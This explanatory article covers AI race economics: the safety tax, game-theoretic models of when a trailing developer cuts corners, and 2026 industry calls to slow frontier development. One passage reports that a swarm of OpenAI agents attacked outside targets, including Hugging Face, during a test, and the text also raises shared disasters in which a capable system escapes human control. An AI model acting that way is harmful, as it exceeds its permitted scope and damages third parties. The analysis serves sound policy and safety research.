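# Safety Standards, Shared Testing and the Trailing Developer in an AI Race

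## The race, the cost of safety and the developer who is behind

In an AI race, companies or states compete to build the most capable artificial intelligence first. Precautions slow developers down, so economists and AI safety researchers ask when a race leads developers to take fewer of them, and whether a developer that has fallen behind is the most likely to do so. They also study what might change this behavior, chiefly safety rules that outsiders can check, openness between rivals, and joint testing.

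Suppose a company is four months behind its strongest competitor. Its new model is finished except for one more six-week round of safety testing. The engineers believe the model is sound, though the previous round revealed a fault none of them had expected. If the company runs the tests, the competitor has another six weeks to sign up customers and perhaps release a better model. Skipping them would close about a third of the gap, but at the risk of a failure that the tests would have caught.

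Formal models of an AI race assume that developers compete for a prize, which may be a market, a military advantage or, in the most extreme versions, lasting dominance over everyone else. The developer with the most advanced technology is the leader, and one behind it is a laggard, or trailing developer. A developer cuts corners when it develops or deploys a system with fewer precautions than it would take without a rival. This definition excludes a company that would have skipped safety tests even without a rival, because the race did not cause its carelessness.

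An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. Suppose both companies would be better off if both ran the tests, but either would lose by being the only one to run them. Both skipping the tests is then an equilibrium. Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied it to the AI companies: all may be safer if they slow down together, but any one that slows down alone risks defeat. With different payoffs, the dilemma can disappear. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, describes a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium once the harm from a system with the wrong goals exceeds the advantage of being first.

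How much risk a developer will take also depends on how much it wants to avoid losing. Modelers call this enmity and write it *e*, on a scale where 0 means the developer doesn't mind losing the race and 1 means it considers losing as bad as a disaster. Two companies with many of the same investors might be near 0, and two hostile states near 1. At exactly 1, a developer that is certain to lose gains nothing by being careful.

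The disaster may be private, harming only the developer that caused it, as when a faulty product brings lawsuits and drives customers away. It may also be shared, harming everyone, as when a very capable system escapes human control. Six weeks of testing protect a company against a private disaster, but not against a shared disaster that its rival causes in the meantime.

### What precautions cost

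The safety tax is the time, money or performance a developer gives up by taking precautions. Machine-learning researchers usually use the term for lost performance alone. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it exactly for reasoning models, which are language models that work through a problem at length before answering. The tax is the drop in the model's reasoning performance, $J(\theta_0) - J(\theta)$, where $J(\theta_0)$ is its performance before safety training and $J(\theta)$ is its performance afterwards. If performance improves, the tax is zero.

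By that kind of measure, the tax can be large. *Safety Tax* (2025) found that reasoning training had made several open models less safe, and that further training on safety examples restored their safety but weakened their reasoning. Training on a safety dataset called DirectRefusal lowered reasoning accuracy by 15.16 points in DeepSeek-32B and 14.64 points in LIMO. A second dataset, SafeChain, reduced reasoning ability less but also restored less safety.

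*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as a loss that safety training "inevitably" brings, but *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives reason to doubt that it is inevitable. Developers often build safety datasets from worked answers by another model or by human labelers, and the 2026 paper tests whether this mismatch causes the loss. Its method rewrites the safety examples to resemble what the model being trained would itself produce. Average reasoning accuracy was 30.2 percent higher than after ordinary training on DirectRefusal, and 21.2 percent higher with another dataset, while safety was maintained. The further the examples were from the model's own way of writing, the more reasoning ability it lost. Part of the measured tax therefore comes from a poor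 training method, and a developer without the better method loses more reasoning ability for the same safety.

None of these figures measures how many weeks or customers a company loses. The best recent example of lost time is Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. On November 30, 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of data. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Amodei called six weeks substantial in an industry where a few months often separate the leading American companies. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, according to the same article.

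Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model, meaning one at the leading edge of capability, to improve future models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The same article mentions a finding by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. At that rate, two weeks with no AI help would set the company back by about one week. This is a rough upper bound, because the company can go on using its older models. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends would cause a delay several times as long.

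Outsiders have reason to treat the six-week delay with some caution. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a skeptical commentary, points out that Anthropic's own documents are the only source for both the original date and the delay. It adds that the company had already told investors in its prospectus of a delay of more than a month, and had warned them that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. A false statement there would carry legal risk, which is some reason to believe the delay is real. The commentary also describes an earlier, longer delay. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up a good part of a lead of several months. A developer that was already behind would fall further back if it waited as long.

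### Why the laggard's choice is disputed

A developer that is behind has more to gain from taking a risk. The company in the example will probably lose if it changes nothing, so if skipping the tests led to a failure, it would lose a prize it did not expect to win. Its competitor would be risking a race it will probably win if it skipped the tests too.

Tan's model takes this reasoning to an extreme. The first developer to reach artificial general intelligence, a system able to do all the intellectual work that people do, gains a decisive advantage and the second gets roughly nothing, so even a slim chance of controlling the technology is worth taking. Tan looks for the point at which a developer is indifferent between going first and going second. The expected loss from a shared catastrophe is the same in both cases, so it cancels out, and its size does not deter anyone in the model. As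 evidence that competition already erodes safety, Tan cites the 2024 resignations of safety researchers from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. The resignations suggest that some employees thought deadlines were taking precedence over safety, but they cannot show that a company gambles more when it is behind.

The cancellation depends on Tan's explicit assumption that the race is already under way and the rival will press ahead whatever anyone else does. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, drop this assumption. In their model, two firms can change speed at any moment, and each sees and responds to what the other does. A disaster ends both firms' profits, and becomes more likely as the leading firm moves further beyond what safety research can handle. Firms race when they develop at full speed and pace when they develop only as fast as safety knowledge advances.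 When the danger is high enough, racing by both firms is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm that holds back can rely to some extent on its rival's own interest in avoiding disaster. Whether the risk of a shared catastrophe restrains a developer therefore depends largely on whether the developer believes its rival would respond to restraint.

A developer that is far behind may also be too discouraged to gamble. Fudenberg and Koh trace this idea to models of research races from the 1980s, in which firms watch one another's progress and a firm that has fallen behind may save its money if more effort is unlikely to win the prize. A six-week delay for testing might decide the race for a company four months behind, but not for one two years behind, which may as well run the tests, or leave the frontier and sell something else. A company with no hope of winning can still release a shoddy product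 for the revenue, but it is no longer tempted to trade safety for the lead.

The trailing developer to worry about may be the one close enough to catch up. How close that is depends on the enmity between developers and on decisiveness, which is how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. Modelers have worked out formal conditions for when a developer gains by cutting corners on safety.

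Proposals to change the trailing developer's choice take three main forms. A verifiable standard is a safety rule for which outsiders can check compliance well enough to act on the result. A developer that accepts the safety tax can then know whether its rivals do too. With shared information, developers learn how far their rivals have got or gain access to safety methods that a rival has worked out. In joint testing, rivals or a body they share evaluate a developer's system, either with the developer or in its place.

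### The calls to slow down in 2026

Until recently, leading AI developers seldom argued in public for slowing the field down. In late July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories warn that automated AI research may move beyond human understanding or control, and describe every company and country as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration" (text reproduced by the newsletter writer thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools that the world could use to set the pace of the whole frontier, but they did not ask for a pause.

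Amodei took up the phrase in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which gave two reasons why he had changed his mind since 2023, when he thought a slowdown made little sense. AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors. And in July, during a test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had attacked outside targets, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei asked companies to take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, without halting training or technical progress, and he thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic committed on its own to the first of his three steps, admitting outside evaluators. The second step, common standards and limits among companies in democratic countries, and the third, coordination with authoritarian governments, require other participants.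 Amodei argued that acting together would let companies gain time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed and promised to admit evaluators as well. Elon Musk, who runs rival developer xAI, also endorsed the call. But according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he thought research was unlikely to slow and companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. The race would then continue inside the companies, where rivals can see less of it.

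Some objections concerned who was asking. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and doubted that the industry should police itself. A limit that binds all developers equally can also preserve their order in the race, and Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who warn that government intervention would mainly protect the companies already ahead.

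The more common objection is that whoever slows down loses. Axios reported that American companies and policymakers feared losing the lead to China, where freely downloadable models were closing the gap. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the September proposal, saying "whoever wins AI wins", while China's *Global Times* saw it as an attempt to hold back Chinese development.

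By the end of November, both leading American companies could point to setbacks from slowing down alone. Anthropic had postponed a training run. OpenAI had paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, and it now cited the competitive disadvantage as a reason for common standards, as Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports. The two companies disagree about who should set these standards. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants legislation, and would give public agencies or licensed testers the power to block training or deployment. OpenAI prefers thresholds that the developers agree among themselves. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, OpenAI argues that a laboratory that slows down alone cannot know whether the others are slowing down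 too. Altman and his co-author, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, did not say who would check that the laboratories kept to the thresholds, or what would happen to one that did not.

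## When a trailing developer gains by cutting safety

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models when a competitor that is behind gains by cutting corners on safety. It assigns a value of 0 to winning, $-e$ to losing, where $e$ is the enmity between the rivals, and $-1$ to a disaster. The model runs over many periods, but a single decision with the same payoffs captures much of its reasoning. The calculation below uses this simplification and does not appear in the paper.

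### A single decision

Suppose that a company that cuts corners wins with probability $w$, and that a disaster happens with probability $D$, whoever causes it. If the company is careful, these probabilities are $p$ and $d$. In all other cases the rival wins. Cutting corners is then worth $-D - e(1-w-D)$ on average, and being careful is worth $-d - e(1-p-d)$. The difference is $e(w-p) - (1-e)(D-d)$, so the company gains by cutting corners when

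$$e(w-p) > (1-e)(D-d).$$

Both sides of the condition use losing as the baseline. Winning is better than losing by $e$, and a disaster is worse than losing by $1-e$. As $e$ approaches 1, the second difference approaches 0, so even a large extra risk of disaster has little weight in the condition.

Say the company four months behind has a 10 percent chance of winning if it runs its tests and a 30 percent chance if it skips them. Skipping them raises the chance of a disaster from 2 to 12 percent. With $w=0.30$, $p=0.10$, $D=0.12$ and $d=0.02$, the condition becomes $0.20e > 0.10(1-e)$, which is true when $e$ is above 1/3. At $e=0.6$, a company that skips the tests gains $0.12$ from the better chance of winning and loses $0.04$ from the extra risk, for a net gain of $0.08$. At $e=0.2$, skipping them leaves it worse off by $0.04$.

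The safety tax appears as $w-p$, the chance of winning that the company gives up by being careful. If testing didn't lower that chance, then $w=p$ and the left side would be zero. No company would then skip the tests, however much it would hate to lose, as long as a disaster is still worse than losing. A smaller reduction in the tax helps less. If skipping the tests raised the company's chance of winning only to 20 percent, the threshold would rise from 1/3 to 1/2, but a company with an enmity of 0.6 would still skip them.

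Tan's argument that the size of a shared catastrophe deters nobody applies to the special case $D=d$. If the rival will run the risk whatever the company does, and the company's own shortcut adds nothing to that risk, the right side is zero and any gain in the chance of winning makes the shortcut worthwhile for the company. So the result depends on how much one developer's carelessness adds to the total danger, which could be a good deal when the two developers are similarly strong.

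The leader has less reason to cut safety. When the laggard is careful, the chance of a disaster is 2 percent, the laggard wins 10 percent of the time, and the leader wins the other 88 percent. If the leader skips its own tests and raises the chance of a disaster to 12 percent, the two companies' chances of winning add up to only 88 percent. Even if the laggard then never won, the leader would do no better than before.

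A developer that is very far behind has little reason to skip the tests either. A company two years behind might be in this position. If skipping the tests raised its chance of winning from 1 to 2 percent and added the same 10 points of risk, it would gain only if $e$ were above 0.91, meaning that it regarded losing as almost as bad as a disaster.

### The full model

In the single decision, the chances of winning and of disaster are given. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford and colleagues derive them from how much each side knows about the technology, and let that knowledge grow. They wrote the model for states competing over weapons and other military uses of AI, although its rules would also fit two companies. The paper is a draft from November 2022, marked preliminary, with a request on the title page not to cite or distribute it without permission. The Centre for the Governance of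 AI (GovAI), a research organization, nevertheless lists it on its website, with an abstract and no journal. It seems not to have been published since, so its proofs deserve more caution than those of a reviewed article.

Two players each have a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3. At the end of every period, a player below level 3 moves up one level with probability $\alpha$, whatever its rival does. Research costs nothing, and both players can always see both levels.

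In each period, the players simultaneously decide whether to deploy the technology and which version. A player at level 2 can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker level-1 version that it understands better, or wait. A player at level 1 can only deploy the level-1 version or wait. One of the paper's examples of such a choice is President Eisenhower's decision to let American commanders in Europe use nuclear weapons if Soviet forces invaded. This made the United States more likely to be able to stop an invasion in time, but it also made it more likely that someone down the chain of command would start a nuclear war by mistake.

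The risk of disaster depends on the gap between what a player knows and what it deploys. A player that deploys at the limit of its knowledge causes a disaster with probability $\delta_0$, the full implementation risk. A player that deploys one level below that limit causes one with a smaller probability, $\delta_1$, the partial implementation risk. An attempt can also fail without causing a disaster, as when a new weapon fails in combat. This happens with probability $\sigma_1$ for a level-1 version and $\sigma_2$ for the stronger level-2 version, which fails less often. Otherwise, the attempt succeeds and the player wins.

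If both players deploy in the same period, the one with the more powerful version goes first, and its rival gets a turn only if that attempt comes to nothing. If the versions are equally powerful, each player has an even chance of going first. A player that fears a reckless rival therefore has a reason to deploy a more powerful version, because a quick victory ends the race before the rival can cause a disaster.

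A player that reaches level 3 has mastered the technology. It can no longer cause a disaster, and it wins as soon as it gets a chance to deploy. The payoffs are the same as in the single decision, and a disaster harms both players equally. A race that never ended would harm each player less than losing would, but this doesn't happen in equilibrium because a player at level 3 always deploys.

Stafford and colleagues examine only equilibria in which both players follow the same rule, without randomizing, and the rule depends only on the two current levels of knowledge. If several such equilibria exist, they use the one in which the race is least likely to end in disaster. They then compare the gap, in which one player is at level 2 and the other at level 1, with the tie, in which the laggard has caught up to level 2.

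### When the gap is more dangerous than the tie

The paper's main result on laggards, Proposition 2, depends on the product $e(1-\sigma_1)$. The term $1-\sigma_1$ is the chance that one attempt with the level-1 version ends the race, by victory or by disaster. The paper calls this chance low-tech performance because, with the risks held fixed, a higher value means a better chance of winning. Low-tech performance measures how much a laggard can do with the technology it already has.

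The proposition holds when the partial implementation risk is low enough, the full implementation risk is intermediate, and research is either slow enough or fast enough. There is then a threshold $\tau$, somewhere between $2\delta_1$ and $1-\sigma_2-\delta_0+\delta_1$, that separates three regions:

- If $e(1-\sigma_1) \le 2\delta_1$, nobody deploys before reaching level 3, and the risk is zero in both the gap and the tie.
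- If $2\delta_1 < e(1-\sigma_1) \le \tau$, both situations carry some risk, and the tie is the more dangerous.
- If $e(1-\sigma_1) > \tau$, both carry some risk, and the gap is the more dangerous.

The lower boundary comes from the players' choice in a tie. If both wait for level 3, each wins half the time, so each expects to lose $e/2$. One cautious attempt with the level-1 version ends the race with probability $1-\sigma_1$, which saves the player that expected loss, but it causes a disaster with probability $\delta_1$. The attempt is worthwhile when $(1-\sigma_1)e/2 > \delta_1$, or equivalently $e(1-\sigma_1) > 2\delta_1$.

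The paper gives only a range for $\tau$, but the single decision from the start of this section shows roughly where it lies. Suppose research is slow and the leader's cautious attempts carry almost no risk. A laggard that waits is then nearly certain to lose, so $p$ and $d$ are close to zero. If it deploys, it wins with probability $1-\sigma_1-\delta_0$ and causes a disaster with probability $\delta_0$. Putting these into the earlier condition gives $e(1-\sigma_1) > \delta_0$. The laggard deploys when its enmity, multiplied by the chance that its attempt ends the race, exceeds the full implementation risk.

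Stafford and colleagues map the three regions for $\delta_0=0.11$, $\delta_1=0.01$, $\sigma_2=0.75$ and $\alpha=0.01$, assuming that a more powerful version always gives a better chance of winning. With these values, that assumption limits low-tech performance to between 0.11 and 0.15. If low-tech performance is 0.14, for example, a single attempt with a level-1 version has these possible results.

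| Who deploys the level-1 version | Wins | Causes a disaster | Nothing happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A laggard at level 1 | 3% | 11% | 86% |
| A player that has caught up to level 2 | 13% | 1% | 86% |

A laggard that hates losing enough gains by gambling, even though a disaster is more than three times as likely as a win. At an enmity of 0.9, the 3 percent chance of winning raises its expected payoff by 0.027, while the 11 percent chance of a disaster lowers it by only 0.011, because the laggard already expects to lose. The laggard gambles when its enmity is above about 0.79 and waits when it is lower.

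The laggard's choice to wait or gamble can greatly change the total risk of disaster over the race. The totals given here are not in the paper, but they follow from its rules and the values above. At an enmity of 0.7, in the middle region, a laggard facing a gap waits while the leader makes cautious attempts, and the race ends in disaster about 7 percent of the time. The risk in a tie is only marginally higher. At an enmity of 0.9, in the upper region, the laggard gambles, and the risk with a gap rises to about 41 percent, compared with about 7 percent in a tie.

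### Capable, frustrated laggards

A trailing developer that catches up becomes safer because it no longer has to work at the limit of its knowledge. It can deploy a version no more powerful than the one it was previously willing to risk deploying, with one eleventh of the risk. Even if it still dislikes losing as much as before, its chances of winning are now about even, and a cautious attempt offers most of the advantage of a reckless one. In terms of the earlier condition, $w-p$ has shrunk while $D-d$ has not.

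The hopeless laggard is also cautious, but because its technology is so weak that deploying it would add to the danger without adding much to its chance of winning. Research doesn't lower a developer's payoff in this model, so a laggard that gives up only refrains from deploying and keeps learning. If it gets lucky and reaches level 2, it competes again as an equal.

The paper considers the laggard between these two the most dangerous, since it could win, but only by taking a risk. It compares the race to one between runners, in which those who are neck and neck fear being caught cheating, those far behind accept defeat, and those a little behind know that a shortcut is their only chance. A hopeless laggard therefore becomes more reckless as it improves, then more careful again once it has nearly drawn level.

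Enmity has a simpler effect, since raising it never lowers the risk of disaster in the least risky equilibrium. Stafford and colleagues suggest that the United Kingdom would be unlikely to trade safety for speed to catch up with an American weapon, while Russia might. They do not estimate $e$ for any pair of states, and there is no obvious way to measure it. Directors of an AI company might see defeat as a disappointing return on an investment, or as handing control of the future to people they distrust. The model's predictions for these two attitudes are very different.

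The leader can become less careful too. If it expects the laggard to gamble, it may deploy a stronger and riskier version to end the race first. Stafford and colleagues compare this to a preventive attack, in which a state strikes because it fears what its opponent will do later. With the example values in the table, however, the leader does better with cautious attempts, because a full-strength attempt carries an 11 percent risk of its own.

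### What the result depends on

The model's most restrictive assumption may be that research proceeds at a fixed speed. A laggard can choose when to deploy and how powerful a version to release, but it cannot work faster. Real AI companies can speed up by moving engineers and computing power from safety work to new capabilities. They can also do the reverse, as Anthropic did when it delayed pretraining and reassigned employees. Adding this choice to the model could make a laggard more dangerous, because neglecting safety research would become another way to cut safety, but it could also make the laggard less dangerous, because a developer that can catch up by working harder has less reason to risk deploying an immature system.

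Firms choose their speed in Fudenberg and Koh's model, and a low risk of disaster lets them race indefinitely, as *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) notes. Stafford and colleagues instead fix the speed to concentrate on deployment, but they also discuss a costly research race, in which a state that could no longer afford to continue might deploy early to end the race. They expect this to be rare because most states would rather spend the money on other weapons or sources of influence. An AI company that depends on investors to pay for each new model has fewer alternatives, so this possibility may deserve more weight for companies than for states.

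The model also assumes that a player can eventually reach complete safety by waiting. Level 3 carries no risk, so a player that waits can hope to win without endangering anyone, and Stafford and colleagues acknowledge that this strengthens the incentive to hold back. AI developers have no guarantee of reaching such a level, because a more advanced system may bring new dangers as fast as researchers resolve the old ones. In an extension of the model, Stafford and colleagues remove the safe level and make full deployment at level 3 as risky as at the levels below it. A large gap is then more dangerous than a small gap or a tie when enmity and low-tech performance are both high, but it is the safest situation when either is low. The pattern therefore holds even without a perfectly safe technology to wait for.

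The paper reports that Proposition 2 also holds for private risks, where an accident mainly harms whoever deployed the technology, and supports this with numerical examples. It cites the more than 15,000 deaths in aviation accidents on American soil during the Second World War, when the US military was moving rapidly from biplanes to jets. When risks are private, a player no longer has to forestall a rival's accident, which removes one reason to deploy early. But the reward for winning still pushes players into risks that leave both worse off than if they could commit to caution. This version is closer to the case of two companies whose products might fail and drive customers away. The paper also reports that the result holds with three players.

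The conditions in Proposition 2 are sufficient but not necessary, and the pattern also appears outside them. When the partial implementation risk is high enough, nobody deploys in a tie, so catching up removes any risk the laggard had created by gambling. When both risks are low, everyone deploys at full strength throughout, and the tie is still safer if enmity and low-tech performance are high. The draft also reports results for a wide range of other values, and the pattern appeared to hold as long as full deployment was not too much riskier than partial deployment and the level-2 version was not too weak. The draft provides less information about the size of the effect. The jump from 7 to 41 percent comes from one set of values, which were chosen to illustrate the shape of the effect and were not fitted to any real technology.

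The model is optimistic because it focuses on the least risky equilibrium. Sometimes a player will hold back only if it expects the other to do the same. A cautious equilibrium and a reckless one can then both exist, and the paper reports the risk of the cautious one. Where the paper reports no risk, both players can therefore hold back, but two rivals who distrust each other may not do so. The difference between the best and the worst equilibrium is largest when the temptation to trade safety for performance is moderate.

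Another restriction could make the model too pessimistic. Because a player's choice depends only on current levels of knowledge, players cannot reward past restraint or retaliate for a past breach. The model therefore excludes the case where two laboratories keep a promise to test their systems because each fears how the other would respond to a violation. Stafford and colleagues name equilibria in which choices can also depend on past behavior as a subject for future work.

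The greatest difficulty in applying the model to AI companies is its assumption that a trailing developer can end the race with a single successful deployment of technology its rival has already surpassed. That is conceivable for a weapon, because the first side to use one effectively may gain a lasting advantage even if its design is not the best. It is harder to see how a company could win a market permanently by releasing the second-best AI system a few weeks early. The company might gain customers and investment, then face the same choice with its next system. Each gamble would bring a smaller gain, so the company would be less tempted to cut safety on any one release, but it would have many more occasions to do so. The model fits the commercial race best if some future system would give its owner a decisive lead.

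### Older models of contestants who are behind

Economists studied risk-taking by laggards long before anyone applied the idea to AI. They usually ask whether a firm will choose a research strategy that makes steady progress or one with more variable results, which could produce a breakthrough or get nowhere. Cabral (2003), in *R&D Competition when firms Choose Variance*, gives conditions under which the leader chooses the steady strategy and the laggard the variable one, and relates this to the idea in sports that the side that is behind has nothing to lose. *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices* reaches a similar result for a two-stage race, where the follower is more likely to take the riskier path even when it requires the same effort on average as a safer one. The same reasoning applies to the company four months behind, which has little to lose from bad luck and could win the whole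 prize with good luck.

In these contests a failed gamble leaves the laggard in second place and does no further harm to it or anyone else, so $D$ equals $d$ and any improvement in the chance of winning justifies the risk. Stafford and colleagues add a disaster that is worse than losing. Their laggard gambles only if it has enough enmity as well as a chance of success, so their prediction is more cautious. Anyone who applies the sports analogy directly to AI in effect assumes that a failed gamble leaves a developer no worse off than losing the race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tests in the laboratory whether people who fall behind take more risks.

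A trailing firm may also choose a worse strategy because it differs from the leader's. If both follow the same line of research, they will tend to succeed and fail together, and the leader will stay ahead. To overtake, the trailing firm has to succeed where the leader fails. *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral, 2000) shows that the trailing firm will accept a less promising line of research for this reason, and that the leader's advantage tends to grow as a result. If trailing AI developers reason the same way, they may turn to unusual training methods for which the leader's safety research is less useful.

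The older models' results for close races conflict with those of Stafford and colleagues. In *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?* (Anderson and Cabral, 2004), two rivals choose how variable their relative progress will be, without changing its average. Patient players take risks when they are far enough behind and play safe when they are far enough ahead. Under a further condition, both also take risks when neither is far ahead, so a dominant player emerges quickly. In the upper region of Stafford and colleagues' Proposition 2, drawing level instead makes players more careful.

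The models' predictions differ because they make different assumptions about knowledge. In Anderson and Cabral's race, drawing level changes only the competitors' relative positions, and extra variability does not lower the average result. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that draws level has learned how to deploy the same capability more safely. Catching up should therefore make a developer more careful if it does so by understanding its systems better. If it has copied a rival's design, or trained a larger model that it understands no better than the last one, the older prediction that a close race is risky may be more accurate.

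Neither of these models lets a player leave. *Hail Mary Pass* (Liu, 2023) adds that option and a running cost for staying in. Two contestants see each other's progress, and only the one currently ahead can win. Each can advance at a steady rate or take a risky path, which may be faster or slower on average. In Liu's equilibrium, the follower always takes the risky path, however slow it is on average, until it has fallen a certain distance behind, and then drops out for good.

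That distance is longer when the prize is large compared with the cost of competing, and shorter when the risky path is worse. If the gamble offered no real chance of catching up, the follower would quit as soon as it fell even slightly behind, because only the hope of a lucky result kept it in the race. In a race like Liu's, a rule that took away the follower's gamble would therefore let the leader win, so a developer that is behind would have good reason to resist it. This pressure can be weaker for a trailing AI company, which can still have paying customers, than for the follower in the basic version of the model, which earns nothing from second place.

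The leader in Liu's model normally takes the steady path when the risky one is slower on average. If the risky path is somewhat faster, but not by enough to justify its uncertainty without a rival, the leader takes it only when the follower is close to dropping out, because a lucky advance would then drive the follower out. In this second case, both contestants take the risky path just before the follower quits. Stafford and colleagues similarly expected that, in a race that ends when the follower gives up, corner-cutting would be greatest around that point.

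## Models in which the leader decides how much safety there is

A trailing developer can raise the risk of disaster without deploying anything. A leader that fears being overtaken may drop some of its precautions to stay ahead, and any disaster then comes from the leader's system. Two models of how a trailing developer affects the leader's choice reach nearly opposite conclusions about one that is close behind.

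### How much safety a lead can buy

The older model comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report that became a journal article in 2016. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$ and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is $c-s$, so each unit of safety lowers the score by one unit, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system causes a disaster with probability $1-s$ and otherwise works safely. The losers' precautions don't affect the risk, because their systems are never used.

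A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a safe AI, $1-e$ if another team does, and 0 if there is a disaster. These are the payoffs from *Safety Not Guaranteed* plus 1, so enmity ($e$) means the same thing in both models.

Suppose that all the teams know one another's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by $\Delta$. If the leader chooses safety $s$, the second team can win only by setting its own safety just below $s-\Delta$. Winning in this way is worth $s-\Delta$ to it, while letting the leader win is worth $(1-e)s$. The second team therefore undercuts the leader when

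$$s-\Delta > (1-e)s, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad s > \Delta/e.$$

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses a safety level of $\Delta/e$, or complete safety if $\Delta/e$ is 1 or more. Armstrong and colleagues justify this formula only in words, arguing that at this level the second team's gain from winning wouldn't make up for the extra risk. The algebra confirms the formula, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) restates it with the same payoffs.

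With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is $0.2/0.5=0.4$, so the race ends in disaster 60 percent of the time. To win, the laggard would have to lower its own safety to 0.2, which would be worth 0.2 to it. Letting the leader win is also worth $0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.2$, so the laggard gains nothing by undercutting. If the leader raised its safety to 0.5, the laggard could win with a safety of 0.3, which is better than the 0.25 it would get by losing. With the same lead and an enmity of 0.2, the leader's safety is $0.2/0.2=1$, so it can be completely safe.

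The formula describes the safest of several equilibria. In the first example, suppose the leader expects the laggard to take no precautions. The leader must then lower its safety to 0.2 to win, and the laggard, which will lose anyway, has no reason to change its choice. By similar reasoning, every level between 0.2 and 0.4 is an equilibrium. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams might reach an equilibrium by gradually cutting safety in response to each other. If they begin with complete safety, the cuts stop at 0.4. Rivals who expect the worst of each other from the start could end up at 0.2, with an 80 percent chance of disaster.

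The laggard never gambles in any of these equilibria. It makes the race more dangerous only because it could gamble, so the leader cuts its own safety far enough to make gambling pointless. The closer the laggard is, the more safety the leader gives up. If the two are exactly level, the leader's safety falls to zero and disaster is certain, even when enmity is very low. This result follows from the assumption that the higher score always wins, however small the difference. In practice, a slightly better AI system might only slightly raise a company's chance of winning. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) varies how decisive such an advantage is and finds that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, so the result for a tie probably overstates the danger of most close races.

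Reducing the safety tax has a large effect in this model. If each unit of safety lowered the score by only half a unit, the leader could choose twice as much safety with the same lead, or 0.8 instead of 0.4 in the first example. In the single decision from the previous section, a company with an enmity of 0.6 skipped its tests even after the tax had halved, because it could only run the tests or skip them, while the leader here can choose any level of safety. Armstrong and colleagues make the related suggestion of directing research towards kinds of AI where taking risks brings little advantage.

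The average risk over all possible leads also falls when capability matters more than risk-taking. The model draws each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum $\mu$. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, the paper's formula gives an average risk of disaster of about 42 percent when $\mu=1$ and about 23 percent when $\mu=2$. A higher maximum makes large leads more common, and a team with a large lead can be careful and still win.

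### A safety threshold that rises over time

Armstrong and colleagues' race ends when one team wins. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that compete indefinitely. At every moment, each firm chooses how fast its capability grows, at a speed between 0 and 1. The frontier is the capability of the more advanced firm. A safety threshold, which could represent the state of alignment research or how well institutions have prepared, rises at a constant speed $g$ between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do.

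There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any time, and the hazard (the chance of disaster per unit of time) stays the same or increases as the frontier advances. The firms care only about their profits, which a disaster would end. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find it easier to hold back if they also counted the harm to the rest of society.

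Until a disaster happens, firm $i$ earns $e^{\alpha A_i-\beta A_j}$ per unit of time, where $A_i$ is its own capability and $A_j$ is its rival's. Its profit grows at rate $\alpha$ when it develops at full speed and shrinks at rate $\beta$ when its rival does. Development itself costs nothing, and because $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, both firms earn more if they advance together.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two pairs of strategies. In the racing pair, both firms always develop at full speed. In the pacing pair, a firm that is behind develops at full speed until it catches up. The leader may race for a while, but then waits for its rival if waiting is worth more to it than racing forever. Once the firms are level and at the threshold, both develop at speed $g$, so the frontier never gets ahead of safety.

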